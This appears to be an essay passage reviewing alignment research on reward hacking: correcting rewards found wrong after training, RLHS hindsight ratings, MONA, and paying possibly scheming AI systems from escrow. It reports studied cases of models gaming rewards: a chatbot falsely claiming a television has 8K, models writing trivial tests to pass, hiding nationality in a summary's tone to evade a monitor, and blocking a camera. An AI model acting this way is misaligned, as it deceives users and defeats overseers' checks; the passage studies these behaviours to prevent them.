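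When a training method compares rollouts within a group, revising one reward changes the advantages of the others. In the earlier example of eight programs, taking back the reward for the trick raises the advantage of each of the other seven by 0.125. A full correction therefore needs all eight rollouts, including those whose rewards were right.

A more thorough method is to restore the model from before the first wrong reward and retrain it with corrected records. If the error came just after update 100 in one of the 600-update runs by Wang and colleagues, the trainer would have to repeat 500 updates, or 256,000 attempts. After the first corrected update, the model's answers would start to differ from those on record. The trainer could reuse the old answers, which would match the new policy less and less, or collect new ones, which would not have late verdicts yet.

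A more practical use of the corrected records is to train a reward model on them. The reward model can score new attempts immediately, so the late verdicts improve future rewards even if they can't fully undo past ones. It will still make mistakes, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

The trainer can also go back to an earlier checkpoint. Cotra assumes that the imagined company could easily do this while Alex was still in the laboratory. Going back removes everything the model has learned since that checkpoint, including useful skills. The trainer also has to know when the gaming began, because any later checkpoint will already contain it. If training resumes with the same early check, the model may well discover the same trick again.

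### Ratings that wait for the consequences

All these problems arise because the verdict comes after the model has been updated. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by simulating an answer's consequences before the answer is rated, so that the first rating already takes those consequences into account. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, modifies the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers soon after reading them.

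In the main RLHS example, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. If the customer rates the conversation straight away, the chatbot can earn a good rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K. RLHS delays the rating until a language model has simulated the customer's purchase and revealed whether the product met the requirement.

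Liang and colleagues measured the true benefit to the customer separately. A purchase that fails the requirement counts as −1, and no purchase counts as 0. A suitable purchase counts as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800 counts as 0.8. For each kind of advice, they trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons, using the language model Llama-3.1-70B to simulate both the customers and the evaluators. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the true benefit below zero, while training on ratings made with hindsight raised both.

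They then tested two chatbots on 200 people, with 100 using each. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
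| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so collecting more of them would not have shown which chatbot was better. Hindsight training also helped slightly on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after hindsight training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulation is inaccurate. A chatbot can influence what the customer expects but not the simulated facts, as long as the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's account of them. In these experiments, however, the simulator only had to look up a product's features. Predicting the effects of a medical treatment or a change in company strategy is far harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause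 and effect.

### Keeping outcomes out of the reward

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and keeps later outcomes out of the reward. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow, so a model can learn to do something now that makes a later reward easier to get. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be, made without seeing what happens next.

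With MONA, the learner that rode its bicycle in circles would gain nothing from riding away from the goal, because the later reward for riding back would not count towards that move.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then passed them with a poor program. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

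In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". It described an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income" and rejected that application. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's score stayed about the same.

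Penalties based on a monitor can teach a model to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. In this experiment, though, the penalty probably did not cause the hiding, because the model still hid nationality in the tone in one run where Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

The third task was a simple grid with two boxes, in which a learner earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. A learner that first blocks the camera with one box can push both in and earn 2. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so blocking the camera earns more as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Learners that took enough future steps into account blocked the camera, but the one trained with MONA did not.

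Farquhar and colleagues then made the reward depend on outcomes again. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's forecast with the result that a frozen copy of the model achieved when it made the decision from the summary. The model again hid nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen copy's decisions depended on it, even though the copy was no longer learning.

RLHS has also been criticised for rewarding a model for what happens later. But the chatbot in the RLHS shopping experiments could not alter a television's specifications, whereas the models in the MONA experiments could influence their own tests, summaries and camera. Later outcomes are safer to use as rewards when the model can't affect how they are measured.

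An overseer's forecast also has the weakness that RLHS was designed to remove, because a model can earn approval by making an action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive for tricks that take several steps, and that a program that stores the expected test answers could still earn a reward. They hope to catch such single-step tricks by other means, and recommend steps short enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

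The main drawback is that the model doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer forecasting the move's value would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for models whose plans people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

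### Paying AI systems from escrow

Developers could also offer a model something other than training reward. In response to Cotra's scenario, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers use a small amount of resources to satisfy a model that wants reward, so that it can concentrate on useful work instead of worrying about its score. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) goes further by proposing to pay models whose aims may conflict with their developers'.

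The developer would promise a donation to a foundation that serves the model's interests, in return for the model's help in making future AI systems safe. The model could direct the spending as long as it did no harm. Most of the money would stay invested in escrow until people could judge whether the model had kept its side of the deal, but the model could spend some of it earlier if they could confirm part of its work.

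Unlike a training reward, this payment doesn't depend on changing the model's weights, so withholding it is as simple as withholding a banker's deferred bonus. The model's attitude to delay matters, as a banker's does, and Redwood Research recommends long escrow only for models that do not strongly prefer early payment.

A commenter objected that the proposal undervalues paying early. Suppose the fund grows by 5% a year and the model discounts the future at the same rate, so delay alone doesn't reduce the payment's value. If there is also a 3% chance each year that the arrangement collapses, $1 million set aside now and paid out with growth in 20 years is worth about $540,000 to the model today. With a 10% chance each year, it is worth about $120,000. Early payments also build trust in the scheme. The commenter suggested releasing money as soon as people can verify that the model has helped,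 for instance by proving that its aims conflict with theirs. In another comment on *Making deals with early schemers*, a reader suggested paying something when a model admits to conflicting aims and more if it provides convincing evidence, since an admission alone might not persuade sceptics.

A model has particular reasons to doubt a promise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what an AI system can know, so it is hard for them to prove that an offer is genuine. The people who hold the money would also judge the model's conduct, as employers do when workers post bonds.

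*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, without relying on long-term promises. This makes payment more credible but excludes work whose value becomes clear only years later, which escrow was meant to cover.
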